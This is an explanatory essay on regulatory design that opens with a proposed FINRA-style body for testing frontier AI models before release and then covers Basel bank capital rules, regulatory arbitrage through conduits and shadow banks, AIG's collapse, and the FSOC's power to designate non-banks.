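In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and testers would check them for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deployment in the US once the process had been shown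 to work. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, based on the same template, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

Under Hassabis's plan, membership would go from voluntary to compulsory, as it did for brokers, but the change took brokers 45 years. The plan depends on Congress or an existing regulator eventually making participation compulsory, since an industry body cannot by itself stop a company from releasing a model.

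Amodei's alternative is a federal agency, which could draw on public money. Congress could give it power to compel answers from any company, including one that refused to join an industry body. It could also handle secret findings more easily. But it would depend more directly on the president of the day. A president could not close it by revoking an executive order, the way Trump ended Biden's reporting scheme, but could appoint leaders who do little. An industry-funded body has some protection from budget cuts, but it depends on the companies it tests.

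### Objections to the FINRA model

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think the model's success depends on unsettled questions, though they don't reject it. Their first concern is money, and they compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

The comparison is only partly fair. Bond issuers could switch to a rating agency that gave higher ratings, but brokers cannot choose a more lenient regulator than FINRA, and AI companies could not either if their regulator had a legal monopoly. FINRA also reserves more board seats for public members than for the industry, though the three authors warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

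A bigger difference is the number of members. FINRA can discipline one broker without much effect on its budget, because thousands of others pay fees. A body that relied on six AI companies could lose a large part of its income if one withheld its contribution. Compulsory fees fixed in advance would reduce this risk. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further by splitting the funding, so that only money from neutral sources paid for writing the standards, while the industry paid for shared testing equipment.

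The science of testing is a harder problem. FINRA can check a broker's accounts against a rule on how much capital it must hold, but no comparable measure exists for a model's tendency to deceive, and a model can change after a test. A new body could begin with what it can check from records, such as who has access to a model's weights and whether the developer ran the tests it claims. These checks would be useful, but they would not show that a model was safe.

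Access to models is also a difficulty, because evaluators now get it at the developer's discretion, usually under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release. Developers would have to grant access if testing became a condition of deployment, but they could still refuse during the voluntary period. The body would also compete for testers with the companies it examined, which have already hired many of the best.

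The authors observe that tests of frontier models will produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no examination of a broker has done. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. It could leave the most sensitive tests to government laboratories, but it would then tell the public less. Allied governments may be reluctant to accept a regulator that American companies pay for, which would make it harder to align outcomes across borders.

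### What cloud and chip companies would add

A body that tested models only before release would miss any that a developer used only internally or failed to declare. Compute providers could provide an independent check if they were members and had to report their largest customers.

If a developer split a run between two cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold, both providers would send their totals for large customers to the same body, which could add them up and ask the developer to explain. The providers would not have to share customer information with each other, which would reduce the competition problem. Chip suppliers could report large deliveries, so the body would also know about developers with their own data centres.

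Having cloud and chip companies as members could give the body some power as well as information. Under the 1938 system, brokers had a reason to join because members could refuse discounts to non-members. Cloud and chip companies could similarly reserve their largest clusters, or their best prices, for developers that submitted to testing. Developers would find it much harder to do without 100,000 chips than without an industry body's approval. But an agreement among competitors to refuse or penalise customers could break competition law, so Congress would probably have to authorise it, as it did for brokers.

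Each layer would have its own duties, and a minimum size threshold could exempt small cloud companies whose customers cannot train a frontier model.

Wider membership would bring more money into the budget but also more conflicts of interest. The largest cloud providers own shares in developers they host, and Google would belong as a developer, a compute provider and a chip supplier. If each role carried a vote, a few corporate groups could control the industry's side of the board. The voting rules would need to count affiliated companies together and treat a large investment as an affiliation even when it carries no votes, as with Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

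## Bank capital rules and the lending that moved outside banks

Financial regulators have been aligning national rules since the 1970s, long enough for economists to measure how much business moved to escape them. The best-studied case is bank capital. In 1988 the main industrial countries agreed in Basel on a minimum amount of capital that banks everywhere should hold. The agreement reduced the gain from moving a bank to a lenient country, but it covered only banks, and its formula required much less capital for some risks than for others.

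### What capital does and why countries agreed a minimum

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. Suppose a bank lends 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the shareholders lose all 8 and depositors, or the government that insures them, lose the other 2.

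Shareholders often want the bank to hold less capital, because a profit of 1 on those loans is a return of 12.5% on capital of 8 but 25% on capital of 4. Raising new capital is also expensive. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) attributes this partly to taxes that favour debt and partly to investors' suspicion that a bank selling shares knows of problems they can't see. A bank with a lenient regulator can therefore lend more cheaply than foreign rivals with stricter ones, and a government that tightens its rules alone puts its own banks at a disadvantage.

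The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors. The Group of Ten industrial countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted international markets. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, one early aim was that no bank should escape supervision. In the early 1980s, when Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts, the Committee feared that large banks' capital was shrinking as their risks grew.

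The resulting accord, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), aimed to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce unfair competition between banks from different countries. By the end of 1992, international banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk. At least half of that capital had to be shares and published reserves. The minimum applied to a whole banking group, including its financial subsidiaries, and countries could set higher requirements.

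The accord was not a treaty, so each country had to write it into its own rules. Almost every country with internationally active banks did so, including many that had no part in drafting it. But the minimum was not very demanding. Aiyar and colleagues note that the Committee set it close to banks' existing ratios and defined capital broadly enough for them to comply without raising much more.

### The same risk at different prices

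The accord gave each type of asset a risk weight, and a bank calculated its requirement as follows:

capital required = amount × risk weight × 8%

For a promise to lend or pay later, the bank first multiplied the amount by a "conversion factor", which reflected how likely the promise was to turn into a loan.

| What the bank holds | Conversion factor | Risk weight | Capital for an amount of 100 |
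|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to a private company | None | 100% | 8 |
| Mortgage on a home | None | 50% | 4 |
| Company loan with a guarantee from a bank in an OECD country | None | 20% | 1.6 |
| Loan to the central government of an OECD country | None | 0% | 0 |
| Promise to lend to a private company, lasting more than a year | 50% | 100% | 4 |
| Promise to lend to a private company, lasting up to a year | 0% | 100% | 0 |

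The Basel Committee admitted that its risk weights involved "broad-brush judgements". A bank had to hold capital worth 8% of a loan whether the borrower was a secure multinational or a struggling builder, so it could improve its return on capital by selling the safe loan and keeping the risky one, which paid more interest.

Guarantees show why which firms a rule covers matters as much as how strict it is. With 8 of capital, a bank could hold 100 of ordinary company loans or 500 of company loans guaranteed by another bank. But if the guarantor was also under the accord, it had to hold 8 of its own capital for each 100 it guaranteed. Together, the two banks then needed 9.6 for each 100 of loans, compared with 8 without the guarantee. Guarantees reduced the total capital required only if a firm under lighter rules took on the risk, as the insurer AIG did when it sold banks protection through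 credit default swaps.

Under the last row of the table, a bank could also carry a risk for a decade without holding any capital against it, by promising credit for 364 days and renewing the promise every year.

### Off-balance-sheet vehicles

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks used short promises of this kind on an enormous scale. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits, companies that banks set up to hold loans and securities outside their own accounts. A conduit typically bought assets that would mature in three to five years. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that it had to repay within about 30 days and replace with new paper. The buyers were mainly money market funds looking for somewhere safe to keep cash.

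These funds bought the paper because the bank behind the conduit promised to repay them if the conduit could not. The capital the bank needed depended on the wording of the promise. Under a "credit guarantee", the bank would pay whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital as if it had kept them. Under a "liquidity guarantee", the bank would pay only if the assets were not in default, and the requirement fell by at least 90%, from 8 to 0.8 or less on an asset of 100 at full risk weight.

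In practice the weaker promise protected investors almost as well. Contracts usually defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, so the paper came due before the assets counted as in default. The bank kept nearly all the risk but avoided at least nine-tenths of the capital requirement.

By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, twice as much as in January 2004. If all the assets behind it had carried a 100% risk weight, banks would have needed $104 billion of capital to hold them directly, but at most $10.4 billion to back them with liquidity guarantees.

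The run began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Investors refused to renew conduits' paper, and by December the amount outstanding had dropped to $833 billion. Investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back, and only 2.5% of all conduit paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. Even the lower estimate is more than six times the capital that liquidity guarantees would have required.

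Several findings suggest that banks set up conduits because of the capital rules, though they could also have had other reasons, such as earning fees from customers whose loans the conduits bought. Most sponsors were commercial banks, which faced the strictest requirements. Large commercial banks with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, which brought capital relief, but this pattern did not appear for paper whose guarantees brought none. Growth also stalled in 2001, when regulators considered raising the requirement for liquidity guarantees, and resumed after they decided in 2004 against a large increase.

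The strongest evidence comes from Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the lower requirement and banks sponsored no conduits. Those regulators did not need power over the conduits, because making banks hold capital against their own promises was enough. They also did not need a new international agreement, because the accord let countries set stricter rules. The loophole was in banking regulation, and any country could have closed it for its own banks.

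### Later versions of the accord

The Basel Committee went on to replace the crude risk weights of 1988. From the late 1990s, banks could use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed against changes in market prices. Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks do much the same for loans if their supervisors approved. Capital requirements could now differ between a loan to a multinational and a loan to a struggling builder, but banks had an incentive to underestimate risk because a lower estimate reduced the capital they needed. The Committee later found what the Bank for International Settlements calls a "worrying degree of variability" in banks' calculations of risk.

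Basel III, agreed in 2010 after the crisis, required banks to hold more capital, with more of it from shareholders. It also set a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of all assets and off-balance-sheet commitments, regardless of their risk weights. A bank with 100 of assets at a 20% weight needs 1.6 of capital under the original formula but 3 under the leverage ratio, so it cannot reduce its requirement below 3 by choosing assets with lower weights.

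In 2017 the Committee added an "output floor", under which a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5. An 8% capital requirement then comes to 5.8 instead of 4.

Putting these final rules into national law has been slow. The EU has applied most of them since January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks. Britain delayed its start date to January 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. US regulators published a draft in July 2023 and, after fierce opposition from banks, announced a milder version in September 2024. They had adopted no final rule by the end of 2025. The fear of putting domestic banks at a disadvantage, which had helped produce the 1988 accord, now gave each government a reason to wait for the others.

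The Committee cannot force its members to act. Members promise to apply its standards in full to their internationally active banks, and since 2012 the Committee has published reports on how far each has done so. These reports have persuaded many countries to bring their rules closer to the agreed text, but a large country can receive a bad report and leave its rules unchanged.

### Bank lending across borders

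Even with a common minimum, bank regulation differs in many ways between countries, because some go beyond the minimum and some supervisors are stricter than others. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) examined whether banks respond to these differences. It measured how fast banks from 26 countries increased their loans and investments in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007, and compared this with regulators' answers to three worldwide surveys about their rules.

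Money tended to flow from strict countries to lenient ones. When a bank's home country was stricter on capital by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries), its foreign lending and investment grew 1.05 percentage points a year faster. When the receiving country was stricter by the same amount, growth was 0.77 points slower. These effects are substantial, since average growth was 2.9% a year. However, they measure growth in foreign business, not the share of all lending that moved because of the rules.

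Houston and colleagues also examined 301 large banks and found them more likely to open subsidiaries in countries with lighter regulation. A foreign subsidiary holds its own capital under local rules, so opening one is closer to what regulators mean by arbitrage than lending abroad from the home office.

Cause and effect are difficult to separate here, because a government might change its rules in response to money flowing in or out. The three economists tried to address this by using country characteristics, such as latitude and ethnic diversity, that other research had linked to how countries regulate banks. Their results held up, but the method depends on the strong assumption that those characteristics affect bank lending only through regulation.

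Lax rules were also not enough to attract banks. They had a much stronger effect when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. In a separate estimate, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights went with 6 points of extra growth in lending from abroad, several times the effect of capital rules. Banks will accept a fair amount of regulation if they are confident they can recover their money.

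Some of this movement may be harmless. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied 916 cross-border bank takeovers between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets' countries. The buyers could have been escaping strict rules, but a takeover can also bring a poorly supervised bank into a group with a stricter supervisor. Karolyi concludes that "not all forms of regulatory arbitrage may be a cause for concern".

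### British companies that borrowed from foreign branches

The clearest measurement of how much lending escapes a stricter rule comes from Britain, where a foreign bank can operate through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate company under British capital rules, while a branch is legally part of its parent and follows the rules of the parent's home country.

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% and averaging 10.8%. Most other countries applied a flat 8%. When the FSA raised a British bank's minimum, the increase did not apply to the London branches of foreign banks, which could lend to the same customers.

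Aiyar and colleagues used confidential quarterly figures on lending to non-financial businesses by 104 banks under the FSA's capital rules and 173 foreign branches. The main threat to their findings was that the FSA might have raised a bank's minimum capital requirement because its loans were going bad, in which case the bad loans, not the requirement, could explain a fall in lending. Official reviews after the crisis, however, found that the FSA had paid more attention to a bank's organisation and reporting than to its financial risks. This was poor supervision, but it meant that changes in the requirement had little to do with the state of a bank's loans, and the data on bad loans support this.

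When the FSA raised a bank's minimum by one percentage point, the growth of that bank's lending fell by between 5.7 and 8 points. Foreign branches filled part of the gap. For each 1% by which the rules reduced lending growth at competing banks, growth at the branches rose by about 3%. Branches were much smaller, lending £630 million each on average against £9.5 billion for a bank under FSA rules, but there were more of them. The share of the reduction that branches replaced was therefore:

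leakage = 3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

About a third of the lending that the stricter rule removed reappeared at branches. The estimated response of branches varied between 2.7% and 3.3% depending on which other factors the economists included, which would put the share between 30% and 36%. They consider this share a minimum for total leakage, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. In preliminary results, the effect appeared even stronger within banking groups that had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain, since they could move a loan from one to the other.

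The stricter rule still had most of its intended effect on the lending studied. Companies need time to find a new lender, and a new bank knows less about them than their existing bank does. The result also shows the limit of a common minimum. Both sides of the comparison complied with the Basel accord, but lending still moved because Britain required more than the accord did.

In a companion paper, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) similarly argue that only international cooperation can prevent arbitrage between domestic banks and foreign branches. Basel III provides for such cooperation in one case. During a lending boom, a country may require extra capital of up to 2.5%, and other countries then apply the same increase to their own banks' loans there. If Britain requires an extra 1%, a German bank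 must hold it against its loans to British companies, even when it lends through a London branch.

This arrangement lets a country be stricter without losing business to foreign banks, and countries don't all have to choose the same level. But it works only because each lender has a bank supervisor somewhere. An investment fund that lends to the same British company has no bank supervisor and does not have to hold the extra capital.

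### Mortgage companies and private credit funds

In the United States, much of the lending that left banks after the crisis went to mortgage companies that take no deposits. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) calls such companies "shadow banks", meaning lenders outside banking regulation, and finds that they nearly doubled their share of new US home loans between 2007 and 2015.

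"Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks" found that banks cut back mortgage lending more in places where they had come under more regulatory pressure, including higher capital requirements. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits, took over part of the business. Using a model of the mortgage market, the paper estimates that regulation accounts for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and better technology, such as online applications, for about 30%.

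That 60% is not comparable with the one-third leakage in Britain, which is a share of the lending that banks gave up. The American figure is a share of the growth of banks' competitors, and it includes the effects of lawsuits and changes of supervisor as well as capital rules. Both studies found that activity moved, but neither gives a general rate at which regulated business moves elsewhere.

Most of the mortgage companies sold their loans soon after making them, largely to buyers or investors with government backing, so taxpayers took on much of the risk of default. Banks that used conduits moved loans off their books but kept the risk. A regulator who counted only the loans on banks' books would have missed the risk in both cases.

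Non-banks hold about half of the world's financial assets, according to figures published in December 2025 by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries. Bank capital rules don't cover these assets, but the total doesn't show how much the rules drove out of banks. It includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, most of which were never banks and are not avoiding bank rules.

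Private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies. In *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2025), Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein examined one type of US private credit fund, which lends to medium-sized businesses. They found that these funds typically had much more capital relative to their risks than banks are required to hold, and that the capital rules made it more attractive for a bank to lend to such a fund than to the businesses themselves.

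This arbitrage is less alarming than conduits, because the fund's investors take the first losses and the bank loses money only if those losses are very large. But it still exposes banks to loans they did not choose, made to borrowers they do not know. Bank supervisors can see how much a bank has lent to a fund, but they usually know much less about the fund's own loans or its other borrowing.

Bank supervisors can limit what banks lend to funds or promise to conduits, as Spain and Portugal did, but they cannot set a capital requirement for a fund that borrows nothing from banks. Agreement among more countries would not change this, because bank supervisors' authority does not cover that kind of firm. A government would have to extend its rules to the fund, or to all lending, whoever does it.

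### The case against a single rule

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes the best-known argument against uniform bank rules in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). Regulators do not know in advance which assets will prove dangerous. If every country uses the same risk weights, banks everywhere have a reason to buy the same assets, and if the weights are wrong, they lose money together. With different rules, a mistake in one country would do less damage, and regulators could learn by comparing results.

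The weights in the 1988 accord give her argument some support. The accord required banks to hold half as much capital for a mortgage as for a company loan, and none for a loan to the government of an OECD country. Greece was an OECD member, and European rules still allowed banks to treat its bonds as risk-free when its debt crisis began. In 2012 private investors, including banks in several countries, had to accept a loss of more than half the face value of their Greek bonds.

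Raising the capital ratio above Basel's minimum makes banks safer but leaves them with the same reason to concentrate on mortgages. If a country raises the ratio from 8% to 10% and keeps the same weights, a mortgage still requires half as much capital as a company loan of the same size. Supporters of Basel can reply that it sets only a minimum, but the leverage ratio, which banks must also satisfy, is a better answer. It ignores the weights, so it is unlikely to be wrong about the same assets.

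The other reply is that when countries' rules differ, some lending moves to lenders under looser rules. The British experience suggests that foreign competitors undo some of the benefit when one country tries a stricter rule, and its neighbours may draw the wrong lesson from the result. Banks can also make the same mistake without identical rules. American and European banks both sponsored conduits because their national regulations, though different, contained a similar gap.

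Romano would keep Basel but let a country depart from the common rules if other regulators reviewed its plan and could object when it endangered the wider system. Spain shows the value and limits of such diversity. Its stricter treatment of guarantees kept its banks out of conduits, and other countries could have copied that treatment. But many Spanish savings banks later failed because they had lent too much to property developers.

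Her objection is strongest against shared formulas for measuring risk, because nobody can be sure they are right and an error in one can push thousands of banks towards the same bad asset. It is much weaker against a shared minimum level of capital, which helps banks absorb losses without steering them towards particular assets, or against an agreement that every lender should have some supervisor.

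## AIG and supervision divided by sector

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance group before the financial crisis. Insurance regulators in all 50 US states and more than 100 foreign governments each oversaw some part of it. AIG nearly went bankrupt in September 2008, largely because of a financial unit that none of them controlled, and the US government made $182 billion available to save it. Later reforms tried to stop risks from building up in the gaps between banking, insurance and securities regulation, with mixed results.

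### An insurer that guaranteed banks' loans

AIG set up AIG Financial Products in 1987 to deal in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bond. In 1998 the unit began selling credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular loan or bond defaults. For example, a bank might pay $100,000 a year to protect $100 million of bonds. If the issuer defaulted and the bonds were then worth $40 million, the seller would owe the bank $60 million.

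A swap works like an insurance policy, but US law did not treat it as one. An insurer must set aside reserves for claims and normally sells cover only to someone who would suffer the loss. A seller of swaps needed no such reserves and could sell to investors who were simply betting on a default. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 exempted swaps from most federal regulation. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, found that deregulation also barred state insurance regulators from overseeing AIG's swaps (Insurance Journal, 2011).

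AIG had the highest credit rating, AAA, and guaranteed the unit's contracts. *AIG Remains in TARP*, by the inspector general for the government's bailout programme (SIGTARP), explains that the rating let AIG sell swaps without handing over collateral at the start. The debt AIG protected grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011).

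Most of AIG's swap business helped banks, mainly European ones, hold less capital. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) puts these swaps at $379 billion at the end of 2007. In its example, a bank has $1 billion of loans. A junior layer absorbs the first $80 million of losses, and AIG covers the other $920 million. The covered part then carries the 20% risk weight for a guarantee from another bank, so the capital needed for it falls from $73.6 million to about $14.7 million.

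The banks got this lower weight, and so held less capital, because the seller was Banque AIG, a French bank under ordinary bank supervision. But Banque AIG passed the risk on through matching contracts to AIG Financial Products, a unit that was not regulated as a bank or an insurer.

### The collapse

A smaller group of swaps brought AIG down. In 2004 the unit began covering securities built from pools of mortgages and other debts. By September 2008 it covered $72 billion of them, including $55 billion with some exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). It covered only the safest layer, which would lose money only after the layers below it had lost everything. In August 2007 the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, told investors that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on these contracts.

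He was nearly right about defaults. The unit recorded no loss from one until the last quarter of 2008, and that loss was $15 million. But the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the market price of the securities fell or rating agencies downgraded AIG. If a security fell from $100 million to $70 million, AIG could owe up to $30 million in collateral even though nobody had defaulted. These payments weakened AIG, which led to more downgrades and demands for collateral. By the end of September 2008, AIG had handed over about $32 billion on these swaps.

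AIG's life insurers had a similar problem. They lent securities in return for cash that the borrowers could ask for back at short notice. From late 2005, AIG invested much of that cash in mortgage securities, which became hard to sell. Between 12 and 30 September 2008, borrowers demanded about $24 billion back.

On Friday 12 September AIG told the Federal Reserve that it had enough cash for two weeks. The main rating agencies downgraded it on Monday, and on Tuesday the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it $85 billion. By then AIG had posted less than $500 million in collateral on the swaps that let banks hold less capital, but officials feared that its bankruptcy would leave many European banks short of capital.

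The government made money on the rescue as a whole. AIG repaid the Federal Reserve, which also received about $18.1 billion in interest, dividends and capital gains, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. The Treasury's bailout programme lost money on its part of the rescue, but the gains elsewhere were larger. Taxpayers had still carried a very large risk that AIG's customers had paid AIG to bear.

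### What the supervisors missed

| Part of AIG | Main supervisor | Limit on what it oversaw |
|---|---|---|
| US insurers | State insurance regulators | Examined the parent only where it affected the insurers |
| Foreign insurers | Insurance regulators in each country | Companies in their own country |
| Banque AIG | French banking commission | Did not supervise the unit that bore the bank's risk |
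| Parent company and AIG Financial Products | US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Its legal aim was to protect AIG's small savings bank |

The OTS mainly regulated savings banks, or thrifts. It became responsible for the whole AIG group in 2000, when it granted a charter to AIG's savings bank. That bank held 0.14% of the group's assets at the end of 2008. OTS staff told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the swaps were outside their authority. But the OTS could examine the unit and restrict any of the parent's activities that seriously endangered the savings bank. The Panel concludes that the OTS had the power and the duty to make AIG reduce its risk.

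For most subsidiaries, the OTS relied on the specialist regulator of that business, as the law intended, but AIG Financial Products had no specialist regulator. The OTS began reviewing the unit's risks in 2004 and asked it to reconsider its models in 2007. The OTS took its most forceful step on 16 September 2008, the day of the rescue, when it stopped the savings bank from dealing with the rest of AIG without OTS approval. Scott Polakoff, the agency's former acting director, later said that the OTS should have made AIG stop selling credit default swaps before December 2005.

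In January 2007 the French banking commission decided that OTS supervision of AIG was equivalent to European supervision. The decision exempted the London-based unit from most British and European oversight but gave the OTS no new powers. Regulators had compared the two systems on paper but had not closed the gap in supervision that both left.

The regulators did talk to one another. At a meeting in November 2007, Texas officials told the OTS that the insurers' lending programme had about $1 billion of unrealised losses, but the OTS did not follow this up. No one added together AIG's two exposures to mortgages either. In December 2005, AIG Financial Products stopped covering new subprime securities because it thought lending standards had deteriorated. The lending programme started buying mortgage securities at about the same time.

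Insurance Journal reports that the Commission thought choosing a weak federal regulator contributed to AIG's failure. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS, 2010) had testified the year before that the AIG unit that sold the swaps was operating long before the OTS became its supervisor. AIG therefore probably did not create the unit to exploit OTS supervision, though the most damaging swaps date from after 2000. More generally, the Commission describes "a race to the weakest supervisor" but rejects the excuse that regulators lacked power, because many chose not to use the powers they had.

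The Commission's Republican members dissented. One of them, Peter Wallison, argued that the Commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly to the crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). He may be right about the crisis as a whole, which began with bad mortgages, but AIG's collapse is hard to explain without the swaps. The Panel also doubts that better supervision would have prevented risks that AIG's managers did not understand, but supervisors with clear powers could still reduce such risks. Texas and other states found the problem in the lending programme in 2007, and AIG had shrunk the programme from $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008.

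### Clearing houses for swaps

In the most direct reform of the contracts, the G20 governments agreed in 2009 that standardised swaps should go through clearing houses. A clearing house becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller, so a buyer still gets paid if the original seller fails. In return, it takes collateral at the start and each day as prices move.

If AIG had been required to post 5% collateral on $72 billion of swaps, it would have needed $3.6 billion before the first claim. A clearing house would also have set the prices, whereas AIG spent months disputing them with its customers. However, AIG's mortgage swaps were custom contracts that a clearing house would probably have refused. Regulators later required financial firms to exchange collateral directly on many such swaps, and that rule would have mattered more to AIG than a clearing requirement.

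These reforms made duties nearly identical within a country, since banks, hedge funds and insurers' trading units must all clear the same types of swap. Across borders, governments relied more on checking that different rules achieved equivalent outcomes. Mondaq's *International Reform Of OTC Derivative Regulation* says a level playing field was always going to be "challenging in the extreme", because so many countries had to change their laws. The EU took until 2016 to accept US rules for clearing houses as equivalent to its own. Clearing also concentrates risk, because the failure of a large clearing house could hurt the whole market.

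### Joint supervision of mixed groups

The Joint Forum, an international committee of banking, insurance and securities supervisors, examined the gaps between sectors in its *Review of the Differentiated Nature and Scope of Financial Regulation* (2010). It compared the rules for credit default swaps with those for insurance policies that guarantee bonds, which serve much the same purpose. When the Joint Forum published the review, its chair, John Dugan, called "similar supervision for similar activities" a key principle, according to the OCC's *Joint Forum Release of Review of the Differentiated Nature and Scope* (2010).

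In *The Joint Forum Review of the Differentiated Nature and Scope*, Estavillo (2010) counts 17 recommendations in five areas, including mortgage lending, hedge funds and the supervision of whole groups. The Joint Forum wanted the rules for similar products to be more alike, and links between supervisors that would also cover a group's unregulated companies. It had no power to impose either, so the results depended on national governments.

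The EU already had a law for groups with substantial business in both insurance and banking or investment services, the Financial Conglomerates Directive of 2002. It requires one of a group's supervisors to act as coordinator, and the supervisors must check that the group has not counted the same capital twice. That check would have been relevant to AIG, where some insurers counted shares in other AIG insurers towards their own capital.

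Under the directive, each company in a conglomerate keeps the rules of its own sector, so their duties are not identical. For groups based outside the EU, the directive relies on equivalent supervision in their home country, which is how AIG Financial Products escaped closer attention. A 2011 amendment made it easier to apply banking and insurance rules to the holding company at the top of a group, but it could not ensure that a foreign supervisor judged equivalent would supervise well.

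### The power to designate non-banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and other agencies. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, the Council can designate a non-bank financial company that could threaten US financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets extra safety standards for it.

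Designation links state regulators, who continue to oversee the designated group's insurers, with the Federal Reserve, which oversees the group as a whole. It also brings a non-bank's duties closer to those of a large bank. The Council has designated four companies, none of which is still designated.

| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The Council withdrew it after the company sold most of its business |
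| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The Council withdrew it, citing AIG's smaller size and reduced risk |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The Council withdrew it after reconsidering the danger |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court cancelled it |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work. It sold most of its assets and greatly reduced its short-term borrowing, which removed much of the original danger. Its parent, General Electric, also had commercial reasons to return to manufacturing, so designation may have been only part of the cause. Prudential was no smaller when it was released than when it was designated, but the Council had changed its assessment of how much harm the insurer's failure would do.

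MetLife challenged its designation in court. The Council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case, it assumed that the company was already in distress and considered only what would follow. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled in March 2016 that the Council had departed from its own guidance without explanation and should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018. The ruling concerned the Council's reasoning and did not establish that MetLife's failure would be harmless.

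### The Council's changes of policy

In 2019 the Council made designation a last resort. It would first look for risky activities across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. If that failed, it would designate a single company only after comparing costs with benefits and assessing how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. In 2023, under the Biden administration, it dropped these conditions.

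The Council voted unanimously in March 2026 to propose restoring most of them. ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a new "off-ramp" that would give a company or its regulators time to fix a problem before designation. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the cost-benefit test and the assessment of likely distress follow the MetLife ruling. The Council would also have to consider whether regulation impeded economic growth. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would make the path to designation longer and narrower.

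In July the Council was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that its September meeting dealt with other subjects. The change may make little immediate difference, since the Council designated no one even under the looser 2023 guidance. It has not designated a company in more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

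AIG would have been a difficult case under the proposed tests. In December 2007 its chief executive put the chance of an economic loss on its swaps at "close to zero", and it still had good credit ratings at the start of September 2008. AIG might well have passed an assessment of how likely it was to get into trouble. An off-ramp could have helped if the Council had acted years earlier, but not in the final days, because AIG needed rescuing four days after saying it had enough cash for two weeks.

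Supporters of the proposal can reply that AIG's problem was an activity, selling swaps, and that a rule on swaps would have covered every seller without singling out one company. *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement by the ICI, the trade association for investment funds, welcomes the proposal. The ICI's members have an interest in avoiding designation, but the argument for looking at activities is a good one.

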